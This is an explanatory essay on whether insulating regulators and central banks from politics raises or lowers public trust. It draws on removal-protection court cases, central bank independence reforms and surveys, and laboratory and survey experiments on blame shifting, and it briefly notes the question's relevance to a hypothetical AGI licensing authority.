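# Does insulating an agency from politics raise or lower public trust in it?

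## What insulation and trust mean, and what the theories predict

Democratic governments hand some decisions to bodies that elected politicians do not run from day to day. Central banks set interest rates, courts rule on disputes with the state, and regulators approve medicines, license telephone companies and supervise banks. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how such regulators, once found mainly in the United States and in a few sectors such as finance, became common in most countries and policy areas. Well-known examples include the US Food and Drug Administration and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. Governments keep politicians at a distance from these bodies for several reasons, and public trust is only sometimes one of them. Whether the distance raises or lowers trust is an empirical question. It would also apply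 to an AGI authority, a hypothetical public body with power to license, inspect, halt or itself run the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

### The instruments of insulation

Insulation consists of rules or customs that keep elected politicians from directing an agency or removing its heads at will. Most of the rules concern personnel. A statute can set how long the agency's head serves, whether one minister or several bodies make the appointment, who may dismiss the head and on what grounds, and whether the head may hold another public office. It can also forbid a second term, so that the head has no reason to please whoever would grant one. An agency funded by fees from the firms it regulates need not ask the treasury for its budget each year. Other rules bar ministers from giving the agency instructions, and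 limits on appeal stop the government from overturning its decisions. In a parliamentary system the majority can always rewrite the statute, as Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) points out in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, so the rules make interference slower and harder but not impossible.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, long had most of these features. The president appoints its five commissioners, who come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them. Their seven-year terms are longer than a presidential term. They also had for-cause protection, which meant the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, not over policy. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners anyway, writing that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's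 *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with him six to three, striking down the protection and overruling the 1935 precedent that had allowed it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

On the same day, the justices spared the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026). They voted five to four to let governor Lisa Cook keep her post while she contests her dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the alternative would turn the protection into "little more than at-will employment" (AP, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). What counts as cause for dismissal remains unclear. The Court accepted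 neither the White House's claim that it could define cause without judges second-guessing it, nor the short list Cook's lawyers wanted, which was limited to inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance (AP, *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026).

### Independence on paper and in practice

The Federal Trade Commission lost its formal independence, which is insulation written into law. De facto independence is how far an agency decides without political interference in practice, whatever the law provides. Researchers score formal independence by reading statutes. To assess de facto independence, they have to look at behaviour, such as how often people move between the agency and politics, how partisan its nominations are, and how much influence politicians have over its budget.

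Scores for formal independence and independence in practice match poorly. For 16 European regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti report that a one-point rise in formal independence went with a 0.37-point rise in independence in practice, but the standard error was 0.43, larger than the estimate itself. Differences in law accounted for about 5% of the differences in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than in law, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less so. With only 16 cases, a moderate link could easily go undetected, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

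One reason for the mismatch is that politicians who give up formal control seek influence through appointments instead. Ennser-Jedenastik collected about 700 appointments of chief executives, deputies and board members at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. He searched biographies and press archives for ties to a governing party, which could be a past office or candidacy, work as a party aide, membership, or (in a handful of cases) a press description of the person as close to the party. He found such ties for 14% of appointees where the law gave agency heads the least independence, around 20% in the middle three-fifths of the legal independence scale, and 35% in the most independent fifth. After adjusting for agency size and age, the rule of law and differences between countries, among other things, he estimated the probability that an appointee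 had such ties at 3% at the bottom of the scale and 26 to 28% at the top.

His explanation is that a minister who can no longer give orders to an agency has more reason to care who runs it. He acknowledges that the data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Causation could run the other way if countries with a habit of party patronage write stronger laws to reassure investors. He partly answers that worry by showing that the pattern also holds among agencies within the same country. National habit clearly matters, though: half of Austria's 18 appointees had government ties, and none of Denmark's or Finland's did. Studies he cites also found that heads of legally independent agencies more often survive a change of government. Legal independence therefore seems to protect agency heads once they are in the job, while giving politicians more reason to care who is appointed. This complicates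 the study of trust, because a citizen may hear that a regulator is independent and read the next day that its new chair used to sit in the cabinet.

### Trust, credibility and legitimacy

Trust is a citizen's belief, as stated in surveys, that an institution will act competently and in the public interest. Credibility is the belief, among markets, firms or citizens, that an agency will do what it has announced. A person can find a threat credible without trusting whoever makes it. Legitimacy is acceptance that an institution has the right to decide, even when one dislikes the decision. A driver who thinks a judge is incompetent, but agrees that the judge was entitled to impose the fine, grants legitimacy without much trust. Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026), however, treat trust and acceptance as the two dimensions of an agency's legitimacy in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, so their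 findings about legitimacy are partly findings about trust.

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific from diffuse support in the 1960s and defended the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is satisfaction with the people in office and their recent actions. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself. A homeowner who is furious about a rise in interest rates, but still thinks the central bank should set them, has little specific support for the bank but a lot of diffuse support. Easton thought of diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that carries an institution through unpopular decisions. Writing just after Watergate, he wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents.

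Survey questions do not cleanly separate diffuse from specific support. Murphy and Tanenhaus measured diffuse support for the US Supreme Court by asking whether it did its work impartially and competently. Easton noted that, under a rival scheme, this would count as another form of specific support, which might explain why the answers followed people's views on policy so closely. Most modern questions about trust in an agency have the same ambiguity.

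Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, tested this distinction with a German panel that questioned some 34,000 people over 29 waves between 2016 and 2024. Consistent with part of Easton's account, opposition to dictatorship barely moved in those eight years, while satisfaction with the chancellor swung widely. But all eight attitudes they examined lined up along a single dimension. They also found little sign of a reservoir, as having been content with the government did little to protect people's wider support when their satisfaction fell. When someone's satisfaction with the chancellor rose above its usual level, their trust in parliament tended to be higher in the next wave, and the reverse was true to a smaller degree. The panel covers one country, and its questions are about the political system, not regulators or central banks. Still, the results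 give reason to suspect that people's answers about trust in an agency depend a good deal on how they feel about whoever governs.

### Three predictions

Economists make the most hopeful prediction, that insulation makes promises believable. Suppose a government wants private firms to enter a telephone market that a state monopoly used to own, and promises them fair treatment. Once the firms have laid their cables, the government may find it popular to favour the old monopoly. The firms can foresee this, so they stay away even if the government meant its promise. Handing the decision to an agency that takes no orders from ministers removes the temptation. The same reasoning is applied to central banks and promises of low inflation. The pattern of legal independence broadly fits this theory, since regulators of utilities, where investors need most reassurance, have more independence than regulators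 of food or the environment. Some scholars extend the argument from investors to the public, especially after a scandal in which ministers looked negligent or complicit. Mazepus and Rimkutė expected citizens to think better of an agency that resists political pressure and worse of one that gives in, but their experiment did not support this.

A more cynical account concentrates on blame shifting, the movement of public blame from politicians to the body to which they delegated a task. A minister who expects a decision to be unpopular, such as closing a hospital or raising a tariff, can leave it to an agency and then join voters in criticising it. This works only if voters know who decided and believe that the minister could not have intervened, so stronger insulation should make blame shifting more effective. But voters often hold elected officials responsible for public services regardless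 of who formally runs them, and Ennser-Jedenastik gives this as one reason why ministers want their own people in charge of agencies. Experiments that vary who took a decision can test how much blame moves.

The most pessimistic prediction is that insulation breeds resentment among people who lose from an agency's decisions. Losers can vote against a minister, but they cannot remove a tenured official, and the lack of a remedy may anger them as much as the loss. The prediction applies only to distributive choices, which visibly make some groups better off and others worse off, such as which town gets the waste plant or whose savings a bank rescue wipes out. An agency that sets the permitted width of a plug, for example, creates no visible losers. Salience, the amount of public attention an issue or decision gets, also matters, because people cannot resent an official they have never heard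 of.

The arguments about credibility and blame can both be right even if trust in the agency falls. Suppose a government needs private money to rebuild the electricity grid and promises investors that household tariffs will rise by 4% a year for ten years. Investors don't believe the promise because an election is coming. Parliament then gives control of tariffs to a regulator whose head serves a single eight-year term. The regulator raises tariffs on schedule, and investors provide the money. Meanwhile, the share of voters who blame the energy minister for their bills drops from 60% to 35%, and the share who trust the regulator drops from 50% to 30%. The regulator reassured investors and drew blame away from the minister by continuing to raise tariffs, which households disliked. A survey of investors alone would make the reform look successful and miss the fall in public trust.

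### Counting trust

Pollsters usually ask whether people trust an institution, and many report net trust, the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it. How they treat "don't know" answers can change whether trust appears to rise or fall, particularly for specialist agencies that most people seldom think about. For example, if 30% of the public trust a food regulator, 20% distrust it and 50% have no view, net trust is +10. If news coverage of a contamination scare then moves those shares to 40%, 40% and 20%, net trust falls to zero, even though the share who trust the regulator has risen by 10 points.

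If the pollster drops the "don't know" answers, the starting figures become 60% and 40%, a net trust of +20, and the later figures become 50% and 50%. Net trust now falls by 20 points instead of 10, and the regulator seems to have once had wide confidence, when in fact half the country had no opinion of it. Dropping these answers would hardly change the figures for a parliament, because nearly everyone has a view of it. So dropping them can shift a comparison between an obscure agency and a famous legislature by several points.

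### Compared with what?

A fall in trust in an insulated agency also has to be compared with the change in trust in a body that is not insulated. Suppose that a recession begins, and trust in an independent central bank drops from 70% to 40% while trust in parliament drops from 45% to 10%. Parliament, which voters elect and can remove, has lost 35 points and the bank has lost 30, so the bank's fall is not evidence that insulation lowered trust in it. The 5-point difference might even mean that insulation protected trust in the bank a little.

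The comparison works only if the recession would have hurt trust in both bodies about equally had both been under political control. This may not hold, for several reasons. Parliament began with less trust, so it had fewer supporters to lose. The bank may have made a mistake that deepened the recession, in which case its losses reflect its performance and not its legal status. Trust in one body may also affect trust in the other, since German experience suggests that disappointment with one institution tends to spread to the rest. A gap in the other direction would be just as hard to interpret. If the bank had lost 30 points and parliament only 5, insulation would be one possible cause, along with the bank's own decisions and the attention they drew.

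Researchers can make the test more rigorous in two ways. One is to follow an agency before and after its legal status changes, alongside similar agencies whose status stays the same. The US rulings of June 2026 allow a rough comparison of this kind, because they ended protection for trade commissioners but kept it for central bankers, although the two bodies differ in many other ways. The other is a survey experiment, which gives respondents different information at random and measures the effect on their answers. Half might read that a minister can dismiss the head of an agency, and the other half that no minister can. Because the groups are assigned at random, a recession could not explain a difference between them. The method is less realistic, however, because respondents who spend a minute reading about an invented agency have never paid its tariffs or lost a job because of its decisions.

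## Central banks made independent by law since 1990

Central banks provide the largest body of evidence on formal independence because so many countries have rewritten their central bank laws. Romelli (2022), in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, counted 2,490 changes to central bank legislation in 154 countries between 1972 and 2017. Of these, 286 altered the degree of independence, mostly increasing it. These changes were most common in the 1990s and peaked in 1998, the year the European Central Bank (ECB) was established. The case for these laws rested on inflation and had little to do with public trust in the bank.

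### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to believe

Inflation that is higher than people expected can lower unemployment for a while. Firms that agreed wages on the assumption of stable prices find that labour has become cheap relative to what they sell, so they hire. The gain disappears once workers expect the higher inflation and bargain for wages to match. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The best plan to announce may no longer be the best plan to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency, and González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, describes it as the basic economic reason for making central banks independent.

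Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out in 1983 what the problem implies for inflation. A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation matches expectations, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point. The government would like zero inflation and 4% unemployment, and it minds large misses much more than small ones. Its loss is then:

loss = (inflation)² + (unemployment − 4)²

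If a government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it, keeping the promise leaves unemployment at 6% and the loss at 4. Letting inflation rise to 1% would lower unemployment to 5% and the loss to 2, so even a government that meant its promise has an incentive to break it.

Wage bargainers can work this out too. If they expect 1% inflation, the government does best by delivering 1.5%. If they expect 1.5%, it does best with 1.75%. The process stops at 2%, where a further surprise would do the government as much harm as good. Inflation is now 2%, unemployment is back at 6%, and the loss is 8.

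| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 4 |
| 0% | 1% | 5% | 2 |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 8 |
| 2% | 0% | 8% | 16 |

The last row shows why the government cannot simply choose zero inflation. If it does so when nobody believes it will, wages rise too fast, unemployment goes to 8%, and the loss doubles again.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Suppose the banker counts inflation four times as heavily. People then expect inflation of only 0.5%, the banker delivers it, and the public's loss, by its own formula, drops from 8 to 4.25. The drawback is that the banker does less to reduce unemployment in a recession. If a slump adds two points to unemployment after wages are set, the ordinary government would use extra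 inflation to reduce it by one point, while the banker would reduce it by only 0.4.

Rogoff's scheme fails if the government can overrule or sack the banker before an election, so the banker needs legal protection. The scheme is also in tension with public trust, if trust includes the belief that an institution acts in the public interest, because it relies on a banker whose preferences differ from the public's. She might deliver what the public wants on average and still annoy people in every recession.

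### Scoring the laws

To test the argument, researchers score each central bank's statute against a fixed list of questions. Romelli's list has 42 questions in six groups: the governor and board, the conduct of monetary policy, the bank's objectives, limits on lending to the government, financial independence, and reporting. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). He averages the scores within each group, then averages the six group scores.

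Under this procedure, the one question on objectives, which covers the bank's statutory goals, counts as much as all 14 questions on the governor and board. Rewriting those goals in favour of price stability can therefore add up to 0.17 to a bank's score, while letting the president sack the governor at will takes off only about 0.01. The power of dismissal is central to insulation, and the US Supreme Court had to rule on it in the case of Lisa Cook. Romelli also found that the score for objectives more than doubled between 1972 and 2017, rising more than any other. So part of the worldwide rise in measured independence came from laws about what central banks should aim for, and such laws need not make it harder for politicians to interfere.

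Other indices weigh the same laws differently. An older one, published by Alex Cukierman and colleagues in 1992, has 16 questions and gives the most weight to limits on lending to the government. Romelli calls his equal weights a conservative choice for a paper mainly about reforms, and he checks his results against other weightings. All such indices score formal independence. To measure independence in practice, economists often count how frequently governors leave, on the theory that a government that interferes will replace them often. This measure is crude because governors also leave when they retire or fall ill.

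### What happened after the reforms

The most ambitious recent test is a paper that the ECB published in April 2025, by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* They followed 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They wanted to know whether a rise in the independence index led to slower growth of the money supply and to greater credibility, which they define by a simple formula:

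credibility = −|inflation target − actual inflation|

A bank that hits its target scores 0, the best possible result. One with a 2% target and 9% inflation scores −7.

The method, local projections, estimates a separate regression for each number of years after a reform. The first measures how far credibility had moved after one year, the second after two, and so on. Plotting the estimates in order shows how quickly an effect builds up and whether it lasts.

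However, governments that reform are not a random sample. Many act after a bout of high inflation, which would probably have eased somewhat anyway. Jung and colleagues therefore use only the part of each reform that they can predict from the laws of neighbouring countries, reasoning that a government surrounded by independent central banks comes under pressure to create one. This method assumes that neighbours' laws affect a country's inflation only through such pressure, which is open to doubt. If reform lowers inflation in one country, trade and exchange rates can pass some of the benefit to its neighbours. They allow for worldwide trends, but not for regional falls in inflation.

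*Why central bank independence matters* (2025), a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics repost of the ECB blog's summary of the paper, reports that a rise in the index equal to the average reform between 1990 and 2020 increased credibility by 6% after ten years, and that the gain persisted. The paper's main estimate, which is not scaled to the average reform, is almost 13% after ten years, with the strongest effect at about eight years. A comparison of countries that made large reforms with similar countries that made none found an effect of around 1%, which took ten years to appear and was still present after twenty. The paper's explanation for the smaller figure is that many countries reformed several times, so a single reform captures only part of the change. All three estimates are positive, but their size depends heavily on the method.

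The effect is also much less general than the headline suggests, and it comes mainly from the years before 2001. It was not significant in autocracies or in countries with fixed exchange rates, and was weak or absent in countries that already had an inflation target. Reversals of independence seemed to do harm, but only 15 countries had made a large one, too few for a firm estimate. Turnover of governors showed no relationship with credibility. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reported that independent banks are "consistently better at controlling inflation", which is too strong for results that vary this much.

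Other researchers disagree about whether legal independence helps control inflation. *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues that legal independence is a poor predictor of price stability. By contrast, economists writing for SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, found that independence makes bursts of inflation die out faster, with the largest long-run effects in developing countries. Jung and colleagues also found stronger effects in poorer countries. A reasonable reading is that independence helped countries that had trouble with inflation and did less for those that had already solved it.

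This measure does not show what citizens think, because it is calculated from inflation rates and targets, not survey answers. The blog's chart notes describe it as how far "the public expects" outcomes to stray from announcements, but Jung and colleagues explain in the paper that they used past data and left out expectations because most developing countries have no suitable surveys. They also judge every year against each country's most recent target, so a central bank with 8% inflation in 1980 gets a poor score against a goal it may have adopted decades later. An oil shock can sharply worsen a bank's score in a year when the public still expects it to bring inflation back down, and a bank can hit its target by luck when the public doesn't believe it will. Performance against a target is a plausible source of trust, but Jung and colleagues did not test whether trust followed.

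### The Bank of England since 1997

Britain comes close to a natural test. In May 1997, four days after Tony Blair became prime minister, his chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates itself. The government would still choose the inflation target. Since 1999 the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey has regularly asked people how satisfied they are with the way the Bank is "doing its job to set interest rates in order to control inflation".

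*Trust in Central Banks* (Ehrmann, 2024), a research review by an ECB economist, tracks net satisfaction, the share of people who are satisfied minus the share who are dissatisfied. It was 40 to 50% in the early 2000s, later fell to single digits, and recovered only to 20 to 30%. After the pandemic, inflation rose and net satisfaction dropped to −20% in the third quarter of 2023, the lowest point in a series that runs into 2024.

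The Bank's legal position barely changed over those two decades, so independence cannot explain a swing of 60 points or more. The law did not protect the Bank's reputation when prices rose. By the low point in August 2023, consumer price inflation had fallen below 7% from its peak of 11.1% in October 2022. But the Bank's interest rate had just reached 5.25%, up from 0.1% in late 2021, and many households were facing much higher mortgage payments. Some respondents were presumably angry that the Bank had let inflation rise, and others that it was making them pay to bring it down. The survey question cannot separate these two complaints.

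The satisfaction survey began two years after the Bank of England took over setting interest rates from chancellors, so it cannot show whether satisfaction would have fallen less or more if a chancellor had still been setting them. The obvious comparison would have been a score from 1990, when chancellors set rates and retail price inflation passed 10%. The British record therefore shows how the public treats an independent bank in good times and bad, but not how independence itself affected public opinion.

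Satisfaction is also narrower than trust, and close to what Easton called specific support. A fall this large makes it likely that trust fell too, but the figures don't measure trust directly.

### How citizens form a view of a central bank

New Zealand made its central bank independent early, through a 1989 act that required the government and the governor to agree on a public inflation target. In *Explaining Central Bank Trust in an Inflation Targeting Country*, Hayo and Neumeier (2017) asked New Zealanders to rate their trust in the Reserve Bank on a five-point scale. According to Ehrmann's summary, trust was higher among people who trusted government institutions in general, older people, and those who knew more about central banking.

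More than 25 years after the reform made the bank independent, New Zealanders who trusted the government more still tended to trust the bank more, which weakens the case that insulation gives an agency a reputation of its own. The survey cannot show whether one kind of trust causes the other, since some people may simply be more trusting of everything. The result does fit the German finding that people's political attitudes tend to line up along a single dimension. However, in a Romanian study that Ehrmann cites, people with more financial knowledge connected the central bank with the government less closely, perhaps because they knew that the two were separate.

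In Dutch surveys from the recent inflation, trust in both the ECB and the Dutch central bank fell substantially. But most respondents thought that keeping prices stable was the government's job, and trust in politicians fell as well. If most people don't know who is in charge of prices, a law that moves the responsibility will have little direct effect on whom they trust.

Ehrmann is more hopeful, based on Germany's experience. He argues that a central bank should seek trust rather than popularity, because raising interest rates always hurts someone, and he points to historians who think the Bundesbank, the German central bank, earned trust by standing up to governments. Jacques Delors, a former president of the European Commission, is remembered for saying, "Not all Germans believe in God, but they all believe in the Bundesbank." On this account, insulation raises trust when the public sees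 the bank use its independence and later decides that the bank was right. The second condition is hard to meet. British households saw the Bank of England raise rates fourteen times in a row, and in 2023 they thought less of it for doing so. Ehrmann also warns that central banks lose trust quickly in a crisis and regain it slowly.

Trust also matters for credibility, the reverse of the order that the economic theory suggests. Among Dutch consumers, those who trusted the ECB had inflation expectations closer to its target and were less uncertain about future prices. A study in Japan found evidence that a fall in trust in the Bank of Japan caused people to expect inflation further from its target. Legal independence may make a central bank's promises believable to bond traders who know the law, but the general public seems to judge those promises partly by its opinion of the bank.

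Ehrmann describes an experiment he ran with Dimitris Georgarakos and Geoff Kenny, which asked euro-area consumers how likely the ECB was, from 0 to 100%, to keep prices stable over the next three years. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of credibility than the gap between inflation and a target. Telling respondents the inflation target raised their answers, but the effect soon faded, and people with little financial knowledge did not respond at all. Also explaining why the ECB had a target and how it helped to steady the economy raised confidence more and for longer, including among the less knowledgeable. Bernd Hayo and Pierre-Guillaume Méon found in *Preaching to the agnostic* (2024) that reporting on inflation can raise trust in a central bank, but only among people whose opinions were weak to begin with.

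Both experiments gave people information about inflation or the target, so they show what explanation can do for an independent bank, not the effect of independence itself. *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence* (2025) examines public support for independence. This support is closer to legitimacy than to trust, and it may depend on who is in office. Someone may prefer the governor to a finance minister from a party they oppose, then change their mind when their own party wins. A rise in support for independence is therefore weak evidence of trust in the bank, particularly where parties disagree about interest rates.

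### Trust as a cause of independence

Comparisons between countries are also difficult because public attitudes may have shaped the laws. Romelli found that countries tend to strengthen their central banks after high inflation, after receiving a loan from the International Monetary Fund, and before joining a currency union. Nationalist governments tend to weaken them. Each of these circumstances could affect trust directly. Hyperinflation, for instance, can destroy confidence in every public body and also persuade parliament to make the central bank independent. A survey taken a few years later would show an independent bank and a distrustful public, and the law would appear to have caused the distrust.

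Social trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, could bias the comparison in either direction. Niclas Berggren and colleagues studied it in 2016 as a possible cause of central bank reform, using a questionnaire they sent to the banks. A country whose citizens distrust politicians may give an independent bank control of interest rates because nobody would believe a minister's promise. If such countries were common, the comparison would understate the effect of independence on trust. High social trust may instead make it easier for a country to let unelected experts decide, and if that were the common case, independent banks would look more trusted even if independence had done nothing for them.

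Trust can also keep a bank independent after the law has passed. Carola Binder, whose data Ehrmann reports, found that about a tenth of 118 central banks came under political pressure in an average year of the 2010s, nearly always to loosen policy, and that strong legal protection did not prevent it. Public opinion can prevent such pressure. In May 1974 the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned his party's leaders in a confidential report that they could gain nothing from a public fight with the Bundesbank, because voters would take the bank's side. Some scholars trace the Bundesbank's 1957 statute to Germans' experience of hyperinflation. If they are right, fear of inflation may have produced both the bank's independence and its popularity, and a survey that found the two together would be weak evidence that one caused the other.

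## Blame-shifting experiments, from street repairs to bank failures

The Bank of England lost public favour as it raised interest rates, but nobody can know how much anger a chancellor would have drawn by raising them just as far. Experiments get around this problem by keeping the bad outcome the same, changing only who made the decision, and recording whom people blame. Machiavelli advised princes to delegate unpopular measures and grant favours themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) quote him at the start of *Shifting the Blame*, a laboratory study that tests whether delegating an unpopular decision shifts the blame for it.

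### A game with fines

Each group in their game had four players: a dictator (economists' term for a player who decides how to divide money), a potential delegate and two receivers. The dictator could divide 20 points in one of two ways. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair split gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator could choose a split or hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it or pass it on. The players were students in Zurich, and each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

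One receiver, chosen at random, could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players, in any proportion. Bartling and Fischbacher used these fines to measure blame. They asked every receiver in advance what he or she would do in each possible situation, so they had answers even for situations that never arose.

| What happened | Average fine on the dictator | Average fine on the delegate |
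|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating the choice cut the dictator's punishment for an unfair result by more than two-thirds. The two players together lost 5.02 points when the dictator chose the unfair split and 5.27 when the delegate did, so delegating shifted blame to the delegate without reducing the total.

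Dictators seem to have expected receivers to fine mainly the delegates. Only 17% of dictators delegated when receivers could not fine anyone, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning dictators an average of 5.93 points after fines, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split, which left the dictator with 9 points minus a fine of 1.31, and the rest chose the fair one, which left 5 minus 0.24. In a ten-round version, the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers still fined mainly the delegates.

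In another version, the dictator could hand the decision to a computerised die with a 40% chance of landing on the unfair split. This shifted less blame than delegating to a person, who could choose. When the die landed on the unfair split, receivers fined the dictator 2.98 points, compared with 1.31 for delegating to a person and 4.64 for making the unfair choice directly.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain these results with a measure of responsibility that divides blame according to how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split, given what receivers expected beforehand. Suppose receivers expect 20% of dictators to choose the unfair split, 50% to delegate, and 40% of delegates to choose the unfair split. The chance of an unfair result is 20% + (50% × 40%) = 40%. Delegating leaves it at 40%, so a delegate who then chooses the unfair split raises it to 100% and bears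 all the blame. If receivers instead expect 70% of delegates to choose the unfair split, the chance starts at 55%. The dictator raises it to 70% by delegating, and the delegate raises it to 100% by choosing the unfair split, so the dictator bears 15 of the 45 points, or a third of the blame. This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in fines, compared with 21% for a measure of how unequal the result was and 29% for a measure of how unkind each player's intentions were.

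If voters reason this way, a government shifts less blame by delegating to someone whose harshness they can predict, such as the inflation-averse central banker that Rogoff recommended. Delegating to an official with no known views would shift more blame but do less to convince investors.

The game differs from public administration because the delegate kept 9 points from the unfair split, whereas a regulator who raises tariffs rarely gains anything. Receivers may therefore have been punishing greed as much as authority. However, a related experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2012) suggests that a delegate can attract blame without real power. It gave an intermediary a choice between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished the intermediary more, and the dictator less, than when the dictator chose one of the outcomes directly. Punishment did not shift in this way when the intermediary could only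 set off a random draw. An agency whose statute leaves it a choice between two painful options may be in a similar position to the intermediary who had a choice.

### Street repairs in Normaltown

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on street repairs. The researchers asked 1,000 people from an English online panel to imagine living in Normaltown, where elected local politicians used taxes to pay for street maintenance. Participants looked at three photographs of badly damaged streets, which they rated 8.57 out of 100 on average. The researchers randomly assigned 250 people to each of four conditions, and most participants read a short notice, supposedly from the local government's website, about who managed repairs from day to day. The researchers then asked everyone how far the politicians were to blame for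 things such as the budget, the standards and the state of the streets.

| What participants read | Average blame of politicians (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed repairs | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed repairs | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private firm managed them under contract | 77.9 |

People who read about the internal unit blamed politicians 4.2 points less than people who read that politicians managed the work (95% confidence interval: 0.5 to 7.8). The private contract lowered blame by 2.7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They suggest that citizens blamed the politicians for choosing a private firm, and they cite a poll in which 40% of people were concerned about companies running public services.

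The unit and firm groups differed by only 1.5 points, and this gap was not statistically significant either. The study is therefore stronger evidence that delegation inside government helps politicians a little than that contracting out does not help them. Politicians also did no better when a unit handled repairs than when participants read nothing about who managed the repairs. The largest effect was the 5.2-point penalty for politicians who appeared to run a failing service themselves. That arrangement may be unusual, since only one of 20 sampled English local government websites described it, while 16 described delegation within the local government.

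In *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a total of 3,600 people in Britain, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private firm did help politicians avoid blame. Delegation typically had weaker effects in the two East Asian samples, as the researchers had expected because of cultural differences.

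The replication conflicts with the conclusion of the 2016 study more than with its data. The original sample was small, so its results were consistent with contracting out reducing blame by up to about 6 points or raising it slightly. The larger study may have detected an effect that the smaller one missed. Opinion could also have changed between the two studies, since the original came soon after well-publicised disputes between English politicians and private contractors. In either case, a politician cannot count on the type of delegate having the same effect in every country or decade. In an earlier American survey experiment, Marvel and Girth (2015) likewise found only mixed support for their expectation that people would blame political actors less when a contractor provided the service, or when more layers separated the politicians from the provider.

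Delegation also had a much smaller effect in Normaltown than in Zurich, about 5% of the blame compared with more than two-thirds of the fine. Participants in Normaltown knew that politicians still paid for the service, and nothing they read ruled out political intervention. The dictator in the Zurich laboratory had given up all control, and the receivers knew it. An insulated agency falls between these two cases. Ministers cannot give it orders, but they usually wrote its statute and chose its head.

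Both experiments also told participants exactly who was in charge, which citizens often do not know in real life. *Who Is to Blame (or Praise)?*, a 2026 survey experiment with 5,000 Italians, found that people widely misjudged which level of government was responsible for public services, especially where responsibilities overlapped. When responsibility is unclear, people fall back on party loyalty. In *Ambiguous Attribution*, Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues (2026) studied health care, for which regional and central governments shared responsibility. People credited the party they liked and blamed the one they disliked when different parties ran the two levels, but not when one party ran both.

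The researchers argue that this need not be prejudice. A voter who already thinks her party is competent can reasonably blame a bad hospital on the other level of government. If voters reason similarly about an agency whose independence is unclear to them, the minister's supporters will blame the agency and opponents will blame the minister.

### Bank rescues and politicians' pay

European banking supervision is a closer match for an insulated agency. After the banking crisis, European Union governments gave an EU body authority over the roughly 130 largest banks. In the summer of 2024, researchers in Israel and Germany tested whether this protects national politicians when a bank fails. They showed 1,724 people in Germany pairs of invented political parties and asked which they supported more. They randomly varied nine features of each party's profile, including whether the party was in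 government, whether taxpayers had just rescued banks, and how supervision was divided between the national government and the EU. This design, called a conjoint experiment, can separate the effects of a bank rescue from those of a recession, which usually happen at the same time.

The team has reported opposite results from this survey on whether EU supervision protects governments from losing support. In January 2025, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues reported in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* that a bank rescue reduced public support for governing parties by 12% to 18%, and that the loss was larger if the EU dominated supervision. Left-wing governments lost 20% to 23%, and delegation helped governments with no group of voters. In April, they reported in *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations* (2025) a loss of 18%, of which governments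 recovered 11% if the EU was involved in supervision. Left-wing governments now benefited more than average from EU supervision, which had hurt them especially badly in the January analysis.

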